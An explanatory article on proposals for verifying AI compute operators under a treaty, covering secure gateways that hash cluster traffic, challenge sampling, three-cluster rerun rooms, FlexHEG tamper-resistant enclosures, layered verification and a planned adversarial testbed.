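Several groups have designed systems for verifying operators who may want to cheat. These designs rely on checks that the operator can't easily control, which replace some of the advantages Google has in checking its own servers. They also require new assumptions, such as that a perimeter is guarded or that nobody can open a case unnoticed. All the designs are still proposals, early experiments or planned tests.

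### Recording what leaves the cluster

A secretly trained model is of little use to an operator if neither the model nor its answers can leave the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. All traffic would pass through a Secure Gateway Device, and the system would work in four steps:

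1. The gateway hashes the contents of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the regulator.
2. The operator stores the data itself and notes which requests and answers went into each hash.
3. The regulator later picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a separate verification facility, which reruns the declared work and checks whether it reproduces the same hashes. The regulator learns the outcome without seeing the data.

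Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. One request produces a 120-token answer, and the next produces a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the regulator challenges that hash, the operator has to supply both requests, and the facility has to reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

With the gateway, the regulator tests whether the declared work produces the recorded traffic, so it doesn't need the operator's reference values. An operator that answered customers with a forbidden model would have to show that an approved model gives the same answers. It also couldn't alter the recorded traffic before an inspection without being caught, because the regulator would already hold the hashes.

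Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, for 100,000 H100-generation GPUs serving customers at full capacity, the operator would need about 1.26 million terabytes of hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic, costing roughly €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and they expect that compression and better packaging of the data could reduce it greatly.

A hash can reveal the data behind it when there are few possibilities to try. Each token in a language model's output typically comes from a vocabulary of around 200,000, so a regulator that received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and match the hashes to read the output. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, because there are far too many combinations to search.

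### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The gateway handles the operator's secrets and produces the regulator's evidence, so each side would distrust a device the other had built. Neither side could prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw.

The design instead lets each side use its own processors and watch the other's through optical splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no chip or software, so it is much easier to inspect than a processor.

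The regulator's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter on its outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator has the original data, so it can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The processor could still leak data through the timing of its messages, so a device belonging to the operator forwards them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the regulator confirm that this device didn't change the hashes.

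The gateway also cleans the packets that leave the cluster. It releases them on a fixed schedule to limit what their timing can reveal, and it overwrites parts of each packet that the operator could otherwise use to carry a message. Some of these values have to stay unpredictable, because predictable ones would help hackers take over connections. The two sides therefore choose them jointly. The operator commits to a random number *a* and the regulator to a random number *b* before either sees the other's, and the gateway uses

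*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If at least one side picked its number at random, *r* is random too, so neither side can steer it.

### How many records to check

The regulator doesn't need to challenge every hash. If a share *p* of the records is false and the regulator challenges *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

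1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a large cluster needs no more challenges than a small one.

| Share of records that are false | 300 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 30,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
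| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 95% |

These odds suit rules about a cluster's large-scale activity, but are much less suited to a rule that a single answer could break, such as a ban on helping someone build a weapon. If one record in a million were forbidden, 3,200 random challenges would have a 0.3% chance of including a forbidden one.

The formula also assumes that every false record fails when the regulator challenges it. If the facility recognised only half of the false records, the 96% chance of detection would fall to 80%. Repeated sampling would help, as long as the facility's mistakes were random. An operator that kept misreporting 0.01% of its records would probably escape detection in one round of 3,200 challenges, but not in a month of daily rounds.

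The list of hashes comes from equipment that both sides watch, not from the operator, so the operator can't leave out a record of traffic that passed through the gateway. The regulator still has to make sure that all traffic passes through it.

### What the gateway can't cover

Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring of the data centre to others. Guards, inspections and sensors would have to ensure that no unmonitored cable or radio link carried data out. The gateway replaces Google's access to measurements and reference values, but it makes control of the building even more important.

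They also leave out how to rerun work exactly. This is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. If the facility tolerates small differences, an operator could hide information in them. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the paper's worst-case estimate of this leak is about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The researchers consider this by far the largest remaining gap inside the gateway. It may shrink, because AI developers have started to release software that gives identical results every time.

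The proposal doesn't cover undeclared clusters, since a regulator can't put a gateway on a building it doesn't know about. The regulator would still need chip registries and the other methods of finding hidden capacity.

Secret work could also stay inside a monitored cluster. An operator might want to learn only which of two training methods works better, an answer so short that no gateway could reliably stop it from leaving. The regulator would need another way to check whether the chips had time for undeclared work.

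The proposal mainly covers clusters that serve a model to outside customers. During a training run, most data moves between chips inside the cluster, over much faster links. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could also place taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, inside a data centre. Taps on the fastest links would be harder to build and more expensive.

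Nobody has tested the complete gateway, though most of its parts exist. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps to record trading traffic with precise timestamps. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A system fit for a treaty would take longer, because specialists would first have to try to break it.

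### Three computers that have to agree

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, describes what could happen after the regulator challenges a hash. It shares an author with the gateway proposal, so it isn't independent support for that design. It mainly contributes a way to examine an operator's data without the data leaving the operator's site, even encrypted.

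The examination would take place in an isolated room inside the data centre. The room would contain at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the regulator and one by a third party. The clusters would use different hardware and software, so that a flaw in one would be unlikely to affect the others. Splitters would send the same data to every cluster, and each cluster would rerun the work and check it against the rules. No result would leave the room unless the clusters' findings matched, and the result would reveal as little as possible.

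Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. The design uses a small, simple computer to supervise each fast chip. The small computer sends the chip the inputs but withholds the answer the operator claimed, so the chip can't copy it and has to do the calculation. The small computer then compares the chip's answer with the operator's.

This arrangement also gives the regulator more context for a failure than an unexpected boot hash does. The draft distinguishes three cases:

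| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The operator can't supply data that matches the hash | The operator has failed the challenge |
| The rerun gives a different answer | The operator's records may be false, or there may be a technical fault |
| The three computers disagree | No result leaves the room, and an investigation begins |

The first case is clear, but the other two still require someone to decide whether the operator cheated. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating them. It leaves that procedure for others to write, partly because the details would depend on politics.

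The draft also suggests a way to look for work that stays inside the cluster. The regulator would fill a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then ask for random pieces of it. If the machine had kept something else in memory, it wouldn't have room for all the random data. The regulator would also time the replies to check that the machine hadn't stored some of the data elsewhere. For a few hundred AI chips, checking the working memory would take tens of minutes, and checking the solid-state drives would take hours. Engineers at Amodo Design, a company that works on AI verification, have begun experiments. The method would interrupt normal work and show only what was in memory at the time of the check.

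The system wouldn't need a chip that rival states both trust. Cankaya considers such a chip close to impossible, and points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Both sides would still have to trust the guards, the splitters and the independence of the three computers.

They would also have to assume that a cheat wants to avoid getting caught. If *P* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss from getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating doesn't pay when

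*P* × *L* > *G*.

To deter cheating with a 50% chance of detection, the loss from being caught has to be more than twice the gain from cheating. A firm that could lose its licence might face a loss that large, but a powerful state ready to leave the treaty might not.

Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. These are targets rather than results. The gateway's packet-cleaning component, for example, doesn't yet exist in the hard-wired form he recommends for a treaty.

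### Guards inside the chip's case

The gateway monitors a chip's work from a distance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that work at the chip itself. In its design, called FlexHEG, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can see the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

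The enclosure would replace some of the protection that Google gets from controlling its buildings. Unlike an ordinary seal, it can prevent an intruder from stealing the key, provided it erases the key in time.

Guarantee processors could also combine signed records from many chips. A regulator could then learn that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without learning the exact number. This makes FlexHEG better suited to limits on training than a gateway at the edge of the cluster.

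Like Google's credentials, FlexHEG could stop machines that don't comply. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless its owner installed a firmware update about every three months. An agreement could require several states to approve any new rules in these updates, which would make it harder for one government to abuse the system. States could instead use FlexHEG only to verify claims, without giving anyone the power to stop a chip.

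In exchange, everyone would have to trust the enclosure, the design and the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device could lock if the two disagreed. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, with one inside the other. They estimate that this duplication might, for example, raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

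International inspectors would supervise the factories and thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. By the same sampling formula, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but under 10% if there were 100. A hundred chips could be enough to break the draft MIRI treaty's training limit within four months, so testing one device in 1,000 wouldn't be enough by itself. Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to buyers at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive a compromised batch.

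FlexHEG can't always reveal what a computation is for. The same search for flaws in a computer system could help someone repair or exploit them. FlexHEG also can't monitor powerful chips that lack the mechanism, so regulators would have to register those chips and watch for large stockpiles.

Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but think the strongest security and most sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), chipmakers could add the guarantee processor to future accelerators as a separate small chip or part of another chip. An early version might use existing confidential-computing features and a custom network card, protected by locks, seals and cameras. This would be quicker to install but would again depend heavily on who controlled the building.

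### Six ways to catch the same violation

A regulator could combine these designs so that a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the whole system. In a working paper published before formal peer review, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip did, in detail | Some suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
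| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computation | The analysis probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Staff may be few or loyal to the operator |
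| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden clusters | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers cover each other's gaps. For example, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work ran, so the regulator would need to combine it with a method such as rerunning samples. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help find undeclared clusters, which a gateway can't find.

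Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, at least one would detect it 98% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, the figure would fall to 94%. They might well fail together in practice, because taps, sensors and secure enclosures could all depend on the same guards.

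The layers have to cover all four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, because six good ways to check declared work don't make up for a poor search for hidden data centres.

The whistleblower layer works better when more people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, but if ten people know, the chance is 18%. On these figures, whistleblowers would be more likely to expose a hidden data centre that took hundreds of people to build than a small experiment. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which would be a poor assumption in a state that punished whistleblowers' families.

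The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to uses that involve thousands of AI chips for several months.

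### A planned attack on two servers

Many of these proposals need someone to build a system and pay experts to break it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to do this on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The servers will run real work at a government-funded research institute. Lucid plans to test three kinds of claim:

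- where the servers are, using an identity fixed in the hardware
- how the operator uses them, by comparing a signed list of jobs with readings from the machines
- which model they have loaded, using attestation from a TEE.

The institute will lead the attacks and write the test plan, which Lucid Computing won't review in advance. The two sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts and will publish failures as well as successes. This should limit Lucid's ability to choose easy tests or hide bad results. The institute also runs the cluster, so its attackers should have much of the physical access a dishonest operator would have.

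Lucid aims to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs and any network traffic above an agreed limit, and to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. That would be a useful start, but a consistent 10% error in a 10,000-GPU cluster could hide the work of 1,000 GPUs, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in 12 days.

The plan covers 18 months of work and reports no results yet. Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 GPUs aren't a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 accelerators, and that it can't check undeclared machines. It cites a progress review by Amodo Design, which found that the algorithms for rerunning work have improved considerably, but that the security of the installed equipment lags behind and test attacks on complete systems haven't begun. Regulators could therefore learn a lot from even a small test about which protections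 fail first.

### Where attestation still helps

Several of these designs still use attestation. In Lucid's system, an added circuit board checks the servers' firmware before they start, and the processors attest to the model they have loaded. Another device compares this evidence with the job list, power readings and network activity. If the servers attested to a small model answering a few requests but drew enough power for intensive training, the regulator would have reason to investigate. To hide such training, the operator would have to falsify several kinds of evidence consistently, which is harder than falsifying one.

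Signed measurements could also help explain why a rerun gave a different answer. According to the MIRI system overview, an exact rerun requires knowing the hardware model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Attestation could confirm the hardware and some of the software. If the operator's log listed the wrong software version, the regulator could correct the entry and try again before accusing anyone. The number of requests changes constantly, so the operator would have to log it separately.

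The operator could use attestation to protect itself too. Before it sends confidential data to a verification facility, it can require the facility's computers to prove that they are running the agreed program. Like a cloud customer, it wants an accurate result and holds data that the computers need.

FlexHEG would rely more on attestation, because a regulator would need to know that each guarantee processor was genuine and running the agreed firmware. Petrie and colleagues recommend building early verification methods on the attestation features that GPUs and CPUs already have. Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer.

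But a flaw in those features can be hard to fix. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that some TEE cryptography is built into the hardware. If that cryptography becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip. A regulator with network taps and inspectors could keep some oversight in the meantime, but one that relied only on attestation would have to wait for the new chips.
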